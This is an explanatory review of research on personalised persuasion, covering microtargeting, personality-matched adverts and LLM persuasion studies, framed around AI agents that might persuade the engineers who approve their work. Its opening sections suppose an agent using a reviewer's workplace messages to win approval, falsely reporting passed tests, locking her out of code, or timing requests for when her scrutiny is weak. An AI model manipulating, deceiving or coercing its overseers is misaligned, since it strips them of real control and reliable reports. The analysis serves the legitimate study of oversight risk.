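# How Much Personal Data Adds to an AI System's Power to Persuade the People Who Oversee It

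## What is being compared, and who counts as an overseer

Personalised persuasion means using information about a person to tailor a message meant to persuade them. Salespeople, advertisers and political campaigns have long done this. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it much easier, because they can write a new message for every reader. The same models now do work that people have to check, and in many workplaces they can read what those people write to their colleagues. How much does this access add to a model's power to persuade them, beyond what a good argument written for a general reader would achieve?

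Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, an announcement about the workplace messaging service Slack, gives an ordinary example of the setting. A product manager notices a bug report and asks a coding agent, an AI system that programs largely on its own, for a fix. The agent reads the conversation, screenshots and documents that colleagues have posted, then proposes code. An engineer checks the changed lines, runs a preview and approves the change for release to customers. Some workplace agents can read far more than one conversation. Slack advertises that its own assistant can directly access all public information in a workspace, plus any private information its user can access.

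Suppose the engineer's old messages show that she handled a bad outage in the spring and that long explanations irritate her. The agent could ignore the messages and send her a plain account of what the change does and why it is safe. Or it could use them and send three lines that open with the plan for undoing the change if something breaks. She might approve either request, so the messages add to the agent's power to persuade her only if the second request is more likely to get her approval than the best request the agent could write without them.

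### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. The engineer's approval is an action, so a definition that also covers behaviour fits better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction and raises the question of whether people "authentically endorse their new beliefs".

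Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion, unlike all of these, forcibly restricts what a person can choose. An agent deceives an engineer if it reports that tests passed when they failed, and coerces her if it locks her out of the code until she approves its request. If it opens the request with the recovery plan because she worries about outages, that is persuasion, and it is rational persuasion if the plan is real and relevant. The agent can also manipulate her without saying anything false, for example by sending the request on Friday evening because her messages show that she approves everything without scrutiny by then.

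Personal data could serve any of these purposes, so a personalised message may be honest or dishonest. Some writers define persuasion to include deception, as Linch (2026) does explicitly in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Either definition is workable, but a fair comparison has to hold the personalised and non-personalised messages to the same standard of honesty. If only the personalised message may contain lies, the difference between the two measures the effect of lying as well as tailoring.

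### The personalisation gain

A generic message is the most persuasive message the sender can write without information about the recipient. The personalisation gain is the effect of a personalised message minus the effect of a generic one. It is usually smaller than the personalised message's total effect, which is measured against sending no message.

In an invented example, a company asks its engineers how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that a certain change should go out. Without any argument, the average is 40. Half of the engineers care mainly about speed and half about reliability. An argument about speed raises agreement by 8 points among the first half and by 2 among the second, and an argument about reliability does the reverse. If the agent sends everyone the same argument, the average rises by 5 points, to 45. If it reads the engineers' messages and sends each of them the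 argument that matches what they care about, the average rises by 8, to 48. The total effect is 8 points, but the personalisation gain is only 3.

Either of the two quantities can be zero when the other is not. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) includes a simulation in which one action beats another by a fixed amount in half of all contexts and loses by the same amount in the other half. The average difference between the actions is zero, but choosing the better action for each context does better than always using the same one. Conversely, if the argument from speed moved every engineer by 8 points, and no other argument did better with anyone, knowing the engineers' preferences would add no persuasive power.

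Linch reviews the finding that AI systems out-persuade professional canvassers and expert debaters in laboratory conversations. For the same reason, this finding does not show how much personal data adds. It compares AI with people, and a model could out-persuade every canvasser with the same arguments it would give anyone.

### Four conditions, and a misleading comparison

An experiment on personalisation can have up to four conditions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used all four. (Microtargeting is personalisation by demographic, political or psychological traits, mostly in political campaigns.) They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to read either nothing or one message of about 200 words from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the generic condition, which they call "best message", they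 told GPT-4 to be as persuasive as it could and gave it no information about the reader. In the personalised condition, they added between one and nine of the reader's true attributes. In the false targeting condition, they supplied attributes that the reader did not have. They told GPT-4 to pass as human in every message, so this deception was the same across the three message conditions.

The table shows the invented engineers alongside Hackenburg and Margetts's results on support for NATO, one of their four issues. The figures are changes relative to people who read no message.

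| Condition | What the writer knows | Engineers (invented) | Support for NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 0 | 0 |
| Generic | Nothing about the reader | +5 | +8.37 |
| Personalised | True traits | +8 | +5.62 |
| Falsely targeted | Wrong traits | +2 | +0.96 |

Hackenburg and Margetts included false targeting largely as a robustness check. If a message for the wrong person works as well as one for the right person, then an accurate match cannot be what makes tailored messages persuasive. Trouble starts when a study has no generic condition and uses false targeting as the baseline. The difference it then reports has two parts:

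personalised − falsely targeted = (personalised − generic) + (generic − falsely targeted)

Only the first part is the gain from personalisation. The second is the penalty for sending people a message that does not suit them, which a sender with no data can avoid by writing a generic one. Among the invented engineers, the comparison with falsely targeted messages gives 6 points, twice the real gain. On NATO, that comparison even has the wrong sign, because personalised messages beat falsely targeted ones by 4.66 points but did 2.75 points worse than the generic message.

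Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found the same pattern with charity appeals. They created mismatched posts by reversing a reader's profile, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. In their second experiment, 642 participants rated the persuasiveness of AI-written posts on a seven-point scale. Personalised posts averaged 4.93, generic posts 4.94 and falsely personalised posts 4.55. The 0.38-point gap between personalised and falsely personalised posts came entirely from the mismatch lowering ratings, but without the generic posts it would have looked like a benefit of personalisation.

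The penalty for false targeting does not always appear. On digital privacy, another of Hackenburg and Margetts's issues, accurate and false targeting had almost identical effects (8.02 and 8.03 points), and the generic message's effect (6.37 points) was not statistically distinguishable from that of accurate targeting. Using false targeting as the baseline therefore often but not always biases the comparison, so one cannot subtract a standard correction from the results of studies that lack a generic condition.

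The baseline also varies between studies. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with an AI with cards that argued for the same side, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared messages with no message. The total effects from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers measure three kinds of outcome. Rated persuasiveness is the reader's opinion of the message. Caffier and colleagues, for example, asked whether a post was convincing. Attitude change is a change in what people believe, which researchers measure by asking them before and after they see a message, or by comparing them with people who saw no message. Behaviour is what people do afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving money.

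These measures can give different results. In the charity appeals experiment, participants could share a ten-cent bonus among the charities. On average, they gave 13.7% of it to a charity whose post was personalised and 11.1% to one whose post was generic, a significant difference, although their ratings of the two kinds of post did not differ. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) accordingly treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude movement as separate outcomes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* relies on ratings. In support, it cites a long-term study in which anti-vaping adverts that viewers rated as more persuasive were followed by lower susceptibility to vaping. It also describes critics' objection that a link between one person's ratings and that person's response does not show which of two messages works better. The donation result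 is a reason to take that objection seriously, at least where the differences are small.

Studies report most effects on attitude in percentage points, meaning points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. They often report effects on yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

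Salvi and colleagues, for example, had people debate either a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The odds of higher agreement with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% greater against GPT-4 with personal information than against a human without it. This odds ratio of 1.81 would turn an even chance into 64%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 26.0% to 160.7%. For GPT-4 without personal information, the increase was 21.9%, with an interval of −16.2% to 77.3%. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not establish that GPT-4 without personal information was more persuasive than humans.

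The 81.2% compares a model with a person, so it does not measure the personalisation gain either. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives an odds ratio of about 1.49 for GPT-4 with personal data relative to GPT-4 without it.

### The people who oversee AI systems

An overseer is a person who rates an AI system's outputs, approves its actions, tests it, or decides on its training or release. Raters compare or score answers, and developers train models on their choices. A rating of how convincing an answer seems is the weakest outcome measure for most purposes, but it may be the most relevant one for raters, because giving such a rating is close to what they do when they oversee a system. Testers look for faults and dangerous abilities, as the Google DeepMind team did when it measured manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro. Those who decide on a release may never talk to the system, and may know it mainly through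 the testers' results.

People who approve actions are by far the easiest overseers to observe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single step, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Persuasion therefore has more room to increase approval of plans. If, for illustration, personal data multiplied the odds of approval by 1.49, approval of single steps would rise from 97% to about 98%, and approval of plans from 61% to about 70%. The change for single steps is small, but it could still matter if the few steps that people now refuse are the dangerous ones. Anthropic has also begun to hand many of the single-step decisions to an automated check, which leaves the human overseer with fewer decisions and, on average, larger ones.

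### What an AI system may know about them

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, sorts studies partly by the source and type of personal data. Four kinds of data matter for overseers.

Stated traits are facts that people report about themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts collected ten, including age, occupation and party; Salvi and colleagues collected six, and Caffier and colleagues four. Researchers disagree about whether such traits are a fair test of personalisation. Teeny and Matz objected that simple demographics were always likely to produce a null result, and that richer psychological data would do better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that these traits strongly shape political attitudes and are what real campaigns can obtain. That is a good defence of an experiment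 about campaigns, but it carries less weight for an agent inside a company, which may not know how the engineer overseeing it votes but may have two years of her messages.

Past conversations with the AI system are a second kind of personal data. Teeny points out in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant. The source of the data seems to make a difference. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared a model that drew on a survey with one that drew on its memory of earlier conversations. For many outcomes, neither source had an effect, and where there was an effect, it generally came from only one of the two.

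Workplace messages and documents can reach a system without any such conversation, so the agent that asks for the engineer's approval may have her messages even if she has never written to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack*, the coding agent gathers context from recent messages in the channel and thread where someone calls on it. Anthropic's documentation for its Slack agent states that the stored transcript includes other people's messages in the conversation, including guests' messages, and that deleting a message in Slack does not remove it from transcripts that already contain it.

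Inferred traits are the conclusions a system draws from all this material, such as that she is cautious or short of time. A wrong inference turns a personalised message into a falsely targeted one. If the agent in the invented example guessed correctly for three engineers out of four, agreement would rise by 6.5 points on average instead of 8, halving the gain from personalisation. If it guessed correctly for only half of them, the gain would disappear.

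Most of the experimental evidence concerns stated traits. It also comes mostly from members of the public who take part in online studies for a small payment. They differ from overseers in expertise and in what they have at stake.

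## Why tailoring could help, and what experiments with human-written messages found

Personal data helps a persuader only if it changes which message the persuader should send. Hackenburg and Margetts write that microtargeting relies on "treatment effect heterogeneity", which means that different groups respond differently to different messages.

For a given set of messages, the largest gain that personal data could bring is:

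gain = (average over people of the effect of each person's best message) − (average effect of the single best message)

A sender who knew exactly how each person would respond could send each one the message that persuades them most. With knowledge only of how people respond on the whole, the sender could at best send everyone the message that works best on average. The gain from tailoring is the difference in average persuasion between these two approaches. It is zero if the same message is best for everyone, even if that message moves some people much more than others.

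### A worked example

Suppose half of the people are type A and half are type B. Message 1 raises agreement by 6 points among type A and by 4 among type B. Message 2 raises it by 3 points among type A and by 5 among type B. A sender who has to pick one message for everyone should pick Message 1, which raises agreement by 5.0 points on average. A sender who knows each person's type can send Message 1 to type A and Message 2 to type B, which raises it by 5.5. Knowing everyone's type therefore adds half a point, a tenth of the effect of sending everyone Message 1.

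Real senders misclassify some people. If the sender classifies 80% of each type correctly, a fifth of type A receives Message 2 and a fifth of type B receives Message 1. The average effect is then 5.4 points for type A (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3) and 4.8 for type B (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4), or 5.1 overall. If only 70% are classified correctly, the overall effect falls to 4.9, less than the 5 points the sender would get by ignoring the data and sending everyone Message 1.

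| Strategy | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 to everyone (generic) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Message 2 to everyone | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Targeting, 100% correct | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Targeting, 80% correct | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Targeting, 70% correct | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The sender breaks even when 75% of its guesses are right. For the invented engineers, who were mirror images of each other, any accuracy above 50% was enough. The threshold is higher here because the wrong message loses 3 points with type A but only 1 with type B. A sender who knows how reliable its guesses are would send Message 2 only to people who are more than 75% likely to be type B, and Message 1 to everyone else. On average, this never does worse than sending everyone the generic message, but treating weak guesses as facts does.

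Improving the generic message can also remove the gain from tailoring. If someone rewrote Message 1 so that it moved type B by 5 points as well, Message 2 would not persuade anyone more than Message 1, and knowing people's types would add nothing. A larger stock of messages usually increases the gain, because it is more likely to contain one that suits each person unusually well. Researchers who relied on human writers could not offer a large stock. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, point out that much of the earlier work assigned a limited set of prewritten messages by fixed rules. The conclusions of that earlier work about tailoring therefore depended on how good the messages and rules were.

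### Reasons to expect a benefit, and reasons to doubt it

The simplest psychological argument for tailoring is that people accept a conclusion more readily if it follows from something they already care about, because they don't have to give anything up. Argyle and colleagues quote a persuasion textbook that makes this point, saying that "the persuader moves the message to the receiver". For instance, a conservative might support a climate policy for the sake of energy independence, while a liberal might support the same policy for the sake of poorer countries.

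A second argument is that tailoring may make people read a message more carefully. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, people process a message by one of two routes. On the central route, they think hard about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they pay little attention and rely on cues, such as whether the source seems expert. The model predicts that persuasion by the central route is larger and lasts longer. People are more likely to take the central route when they are motivated, for example by interest in the topic, so a message about the reader's own situation has a better chance of a careful reading. But Argyle and colleagues note that, in political research, closer scrutiny has sometimes increased persuasion and sometimes increased resistance. If tailoring works mainly by drawing attention, it should help strong arguments much more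 than weak ones.

Some evidence suggests that matching a message to its readers makes them less wary instead. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes work by Ribeiro and colleagues on adverts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert campaigns on American social media. In a representative survey, voters whose ethnicity matched the one implied by an advert's targeting were less likely to identify misinformation in it and less likely to report it. Researchers cannot assign ethnicity at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still useful because most studies measure only whether readers agreed, not whether they noticed something wrong.

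However, knowing a person's traits is not enough to know what will persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a language model may reduce the varied opinions of, say, Democrats to a single typical view, and so write messages that readers find stereotyped or off-putting. Human writers can also misjudge their readers. Tom Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people are bad at discounting their own reaction to an advert when they judge how it will affect someone unlike them. Young, highly political campaign staff may assume that what works on them will work on swing voters. A tailored message from such a writer could easily do worse than a tested, untailored one.

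A more basic doubt is that people who differ greatly in their opinions may still respond to the same arguments in much the same way. A strong piece of evidence might move a sceptic from 20 to 25 and a supporter from 70 to 75. In that case, even traits that predicted their opinions very well would not help in choosing a message for each of them.

Finally, some of what advertisers call targeting is choosing whom to address. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) gives the example of an advert about someone's vulgar behaviour. Shown to everyone, it is wasted on people who do not care about politics and on people who do not mind vulgarity. It also reaches people who do mind, but whom a different message would have influenced more. Personalising the message adds persuasive power only with this last group. An advertiser saves money by skipping the others, but an AI agent that needs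 one particular engineer's approval cannot switch to someone more receptive. The same article cites a finding by Endres that messages on specific issues, sent to selected voters, raised support for the candidate who sent them and lowered support for the opponent. This shows that targeted messages can work, but not whether they work better than a good generic message would have with the same voters.

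### Personality-matched adverts on Facebook

The best-known evidence for psychological tailoring comes from three field experiments on Facebook, which together reached about 3.7 million people (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*). The researchers could not give millions of users a personality questionnaire, so they targeted adverts using people's Likes. They chose Likes that went with extreme personality scores in a database of earlier volunteers who had completed a questionnaire. For example, people who liked the television series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and people who liked the page "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

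In the first experiment, the researchers advertised a beauty retailer to women, showing adverts designed for extraverts and adverts designed for introverts to both groups. The second experiment advertised a crossword app in the same way, with adverts for people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that includes liking novelty over the familiar. The odds of buying a beauty product were 1.54 times as high among users who saw a matching advert as among those who saw a mismatched one (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90). For installing the app, the ratio was 1.31 (1.09 to 1.58). Matching increased clicks in the second experiment but not in the first.

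Both ratios use mismatched adverts as the baseline, but the published counts make it possible to separate the benefit of personalising an advert from the penalty for mismatching it. The table gives purchases or installs per million people reached, calculated from those counts.

| Audience | Matching advert | Mismatched advert |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty products | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverts, beauty products | 144 | 114 |
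| Low openness, crossword app | 9,555 | 4,145 |
| High openness, crossword app | 4,782 | 5,367 |

For the beauty retailer, the best single choice would have been to show everyone the introverted advert. With introverted and extraverted audiences of equal size, that would have brought about 136 purchases per million, against 151 with matching. Knowing who was introverted therefore increased purchases by about 11%, not 54%. Even the 11% is uncertain, because it depends entirely on extraverts responding better to the extraverted advert (144 purchases per million, against 114). That difference is based on 207 purchases and could plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.09).

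Tailoring produced no gain for the crossword app. The advert for people low in openness did best with both audiences, although the difference among people high in openness was not statistically significant. A company that showed this advert to everyone would have done at least as well as one that matched adverts to personality. These calculations may also overstate the benefit of tailoring, because every advert in the two experiments was written for one end of a personality scale, and a good advert for a general audience might have done better than any of them.

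Only the third experiment included an untailored message. A games company had been advertising a bubble-shooting game to people who liked similar games, promising "intense action and brain-bending puzzles". Matz and colleagues worked out from the Likes that this audience leaned towards introversion, so they wrote an alternative text in which they asked whether the reader had had a hard day and offered a puzzle to wind down with. The game was installed by 0.32% of the people who saw the company's text and 0.37% of those who saw the new one, an odds ratio of 1.15 (1.05 to 1.27). That is about five extra installs for every 10,000 people reached.

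This is a fairer baseline, but the company's text was just the one it was already using, and the new text may simply have been better advertising. Ruling that out would require showing both texts to extraverts as well. Matz and colleagues report a further analysis indicating that general appeal does not explain the whole effect. The article's abstract combines the results as "up to 50% more purchases" than mismatched or unpersonalised adverts, but the increase was about 50% over mismatched adverts and 15% over unpersonalised ones.

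Matz and colleagues call their estimates conservative because they guessed each user's personality from a single Like, and a full history would be far more accurate. This is reasonable, and it matters for any system that can read years of someone's messages. But they also chose the Likes with the most extreme average scores. Most people are closer to the middle of the scale, where matching the message to their personality should make less difference.

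Critics raised a more serious problem, which affects all three experiments. Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, but the company's algorithms determine who in that audience sees each advert, favouring people who seem likely to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson argued in a 2018 letter to the journal that this undermines the comparison, because a difference in purchases may come from who saw the adverts rather than what they said. Braun and Schwartz (2024) make the same criticism of advertising platforms' testing tools in general. The counts in the crossword experiment don't look like an even random split. In the low-openness audience, the matching advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. This imbalance may be a sign of the problem, but unequal spending could also have caused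 it.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues accept that optimisation algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but think these algorithms are unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The beauty experiment gives them some support. If the algorithm had found keener shoppers for just one of the adverts, that advert should have done better with both audiences. To produce the actual result, it would have had to find keener shoppers for the introverted advert among introverts and for the extraverted advert among extraverts. That is less likely, but still possible because platforms optimise each advert separately. The third experiment had one audience and two adverts, so it could not show such a pattern.

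Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the original findings refute the effectiveness of psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Reply to Sharp et al.* Stafford reviewed studies of personality-matched adverts more broadly and concludes that the studies either have confounds of this kind or show no significant gain over unpersonalised messages. The 2017 experiments suggest that a badly matched advert can lose a company sales, but they seem to offer little evidence that a matched advert beats a good generic one.

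### How much responses to political adverts vary

Political scientists have asked whether people's responses differ enough for targeting to be worthwhile. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reported the largest early test. It comprised 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, with 49 adverts and about 34,000 participants. Each week, they randomly assigned people to watch either current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then asked them about the candidates.

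The average campaign advert shifted a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on voting intentions was not distinguishable from zero. Coppock and colleagues checked whether the small average hid large effects that cancelled out, as would happen if an advert won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. They found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, early and late in the campaign, and for both attack and positive adverts.

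If every advert moves every group by about the same amount, the gain in the formula is close to zero. Suppose two messages are equally good on average. Each person's better message beats the average of the two by half the difference between them. If those differences follow a bell curve across people, the gain from perfect knowledge is about 0.4 times their standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standard deviation of 1 point would therefore give a gain of only about 0.4 points.

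Coppock and colleagues' results do not prove that people would respond uniformly to messages written for one of them. The study compared broad groups, and people within a group may differ in ways that party and state do not capture. The adverts were also made for television, where a campaign has good reason to avoid material that appeals to some viewers and alienates others.

*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) re-analyses a test of online climate adverts aimed at Republicans and reports enormous differences in how people reacted. On average, the adverts raised Republicans' belief that climate change is happening by 7 points. An algorithm predicted the effect on each participant. In the tenth of the sample with the worst predicted reaction, belief was 45 points lower among those assigned to the adverts than among those who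 saw none, and in the tenth with the best, it was 64 points higher.

Campaigns could gain a great deal from targeting if effects were that large, but these figures are dozens of times larger than the effects of campaign adverts. An algorithm that searches many combinations of traits will find some groups with extreme results by luck, and those results usually shrink when researchers test the same groups again. The figures also compare adverts with no adverts, so even if they were right, a campaign could use them to decide whom to leave alone but would learn little about which message to send to the rest.

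### Choosing among tested adverts

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, came closest to measuring the gain as the formula defines it. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first tested video adverts on more than 23,000 people. The adverts concerned either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration reform, or universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Each participant watched one video or, in the control group, read only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used the answers to train a machine-learning model to predict which video would work best for which kind of person.

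They then recruited over 5,000 new participants and compared three strategies for choosing a video. One group saw the video that had done best on average in the first phase, a second saw a video picked at random, and a third saw the video that the model chose for them based on one to four personal characteristics. A control group again read only the basic information. This design avoids the main weaknesses of the Facebook experiments because the researchers controlled who saw what, they tested the generic message before using it, and their estimate of tailoring's effect accounts for the model's mistakes.

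Targeting beat the best single video by about 70% on average, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues. According to a summary of the study by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted messages on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the single best message. There was little sign of a benefit on basic income.

The model did as well with one characteristic, such as party affiliation, as with several. One possible reason is that most of the useful variation between people lies along a single political dimension. Another is that using more characteristics leaves fewer people in each group. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into sixteen groups instead of two, so the estimate of which video suits each group rests on about an eighth as many people and can be less reliable. If the first explanation is right, a long record of someone's messages would probably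 add little to an AI system's power to persuade them, whereas better predictions could overcome the second problem.

In a second study, Tappin and colleagues used targeting to decide which issue to raise with each person, as when a campaign sends one voter an advert about taxes and another an advert about health care. This time, they found no evidence that targeting worked better than showing everyone the same high-quality, pretested advert. Targeting did clearly beat a strategy with neither testing nor targeting. A campaign that switched from untested adverts to tested, targeted ones would therefore see an improvement, and might credit the personal data for a gain that came from testing.

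Other research confirms how much testing alone can achieve. For *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained the full archive of 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and over 500,000 respondents. Because they had every experiment, the results are not skewed by selective publication of successes. The average advert moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the less prominent races of 2018, by 1.2 points in those of 2020 and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The effects of individual adverts varied by a small but politically meaningful amount. *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt's doctoral thesis at MIT, finds that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same aim. A sender can use testing to find the more effective messages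 without knowing anything about the recipient.

If the 70% gain carried over to an advert that moves people by 1.2 points, one of the averages above, personalisation would add about 0.8 points. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that campaigns which do not target may be "leaving persuasive power on the table", but that targeting is "clearly not mind control". Rand added that a company selling goods online learns at once whether an advert worked and can keep improving its choices, whereas a campaign rarely finds out how someone voted. An agent that asks for approvals is more like the company, because it gets an answer each time.

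A smaller experiment with a similar design gave weaker results. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested five adverts against Joe Biden during the 2020 presidential campaign. Participants in the control group saw one at random, and their responses were used to train a model to select adverts for the others. Targeting had no significant effect on average, although it did in some groups. An earlier draft by Harukawa had highlighted one of these groups, voters with no party allegiance who had not yet voted. Among them, targeting raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. Such results call for caution when there is no overall effect, because a study with many subgroups will usually find a few striking differences. The study also compared targeting with an advert picked at random, which is easier to beat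 than the best of the five.

### Tailored health messages and other matched messages

Health researchers have tested tailoring for much longer than political scientists, and on behaviour that matters to the participants. In a typical study, smokers fill in a questionnaire about how much they smoke, why they want to stop and why earlier attempts failed. A computer program then assembles a letter or booklet from paragraphs that fit their answers. Other smokers receive a standard booklet or nothing. Months later, the researchers ask all of them whether they have stopped.

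Noar, Benac and Harris (2007), in *Does Tailoring Matter?*, combined 57 studies of tailored printed materials, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing behaviour was 0.074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, that would mean roughly 54% of the tailored group did so and 46% of the comparison group. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) reviewed 88 computer-tailored programmes on smoking, diet, exercise and breast cancer screening. They found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations, which would put the typical participant in a tailored programme ahead of about 57% of the comparison group.

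These effects are small but reliable, and doctors value small changes in smoking across a large population. But they overstate the gain from personalisation where the comparison group received no material. Noar and colleagues found that the type of comparison affected the size of the result. Unlike a political advert, tailored health material also often gives people facts about themselves, such as how their diet compares with the recommendations, and these may be useful regardless of how well the wording suits them. Most recipients also have some wish to change, so the material helps them towards a goal of their own.

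Research on message matching covers a wider range of topics, from consumer goods to charity. The largest synthesis, by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022), combined 702 experimental tests in which researchers fitted a message to people's motives, for example by stressing gains to those who pursue success and safety to those who fear failure. Matched messages were more persuasive on average. But the classic experiment in this field, like the first two Facebook experiments, uses two messages and two kinds of people, with no message for a general audience.

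## Experiments with single messages written by AI

With language models, researchers no longer had to choose from a small stock of prewritten messages. From 2023 onwards, several teams tested personalisation using language models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer systems surpassed these models long ago, so the effect sizes are now mainly of historical interest. The experimental designs matter more, because later experiments share many of their strengths and faults.

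### Adverts matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive results in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They ran seven sub-studies with a combined sample of 1,788 and concluded that ChatGPT's personalised messages have significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. In six of the seven, however, they included no generic message and only compared messages written for different kinds of people.

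In the first sub-study, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw the two adverts together, marked on an 11-point scale which one they found more effective, and then filled in a personality questionnaire. For each additional standard deviation of extraversion, participants' ratings favoured the extraverted advert by a further 0.40 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness gave similar results, but agreeableness did not. The experiment did not include a generic iPhone advert, so it could not show whether a matched advert would be more effective than a generic one.

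| Sub-study | Sample | Messages compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone adverts for opposite ends of a trait | Matching effect for three of four traits |
| 1b | 471 | Same adverts, some with a disclosure | Same three traits |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker adverts, exercise appeals and climate appeals for different traits or values | Effect for two of four traits (sneakers), none (exercise), three of five moral values (climate) |
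| 3a | 192 | iPhone adverts for different traits, rated singly | Higher ratings for both traits analysed, higher willingness to pay for one |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches for liberal or conservative values | Higher ratings and slightly larger intended donations |
| 3c | 320 | One of two opposed messages per topic | Higher ratings, no significant effect on money |
| 4 | 297 | Personalised and generic adverts | Gain for a trip to Rome, no significant gain for sneakers |

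In the last sub-study, Matz and colleagues invited back people whose personality scores they already had. They picked the trait on which each person was furthest from average and asked GPT-3.5 to write that person an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. They left the trait out of the prompt for the generic adverts.

Participants who saw the personalised Rome advert first rated it 0.43 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than others rated the generic one. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, on a slider that ran to $2,000. Everyone then rated the other version. Comparing each person's two answers gave smaller but still statistically significant differences of 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, the gains on first viewing were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was statistically significant.

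Even the Rome result may not come from matching. In the examples that Matz and colleagues published, the generic advert has about 70 words and ends in hashtags, while the three personalised adverts have roughly 95 to 120 words and more detail about the trip. Naming a type of reader may have led GPT-3.5 to write a longer, more detailed advert. A false targeting condition could have tested this, because adverts for the wrong personality would have been just as long and detailed. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of their results reflects a benefit from matching and how much reflects a penalty for mismatching.

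Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political adverts, also without a generic condition. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite each of a set of real Facebook adverts in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 British participants per model rated ten adverts each for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. The researchers measured mismatch as the distance, in standard deviations, between a participant's openness and an advert's. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's adverts and by 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The drops were 0.07 and 0.08 points in two experiments with the original human-written adverts.

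Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they could matter across an electorate. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted a person as persuaded if the rating passed the midpoint of the scale. A perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people than a typical mismatch, and the best match persuaded 11,405 more than the worst.

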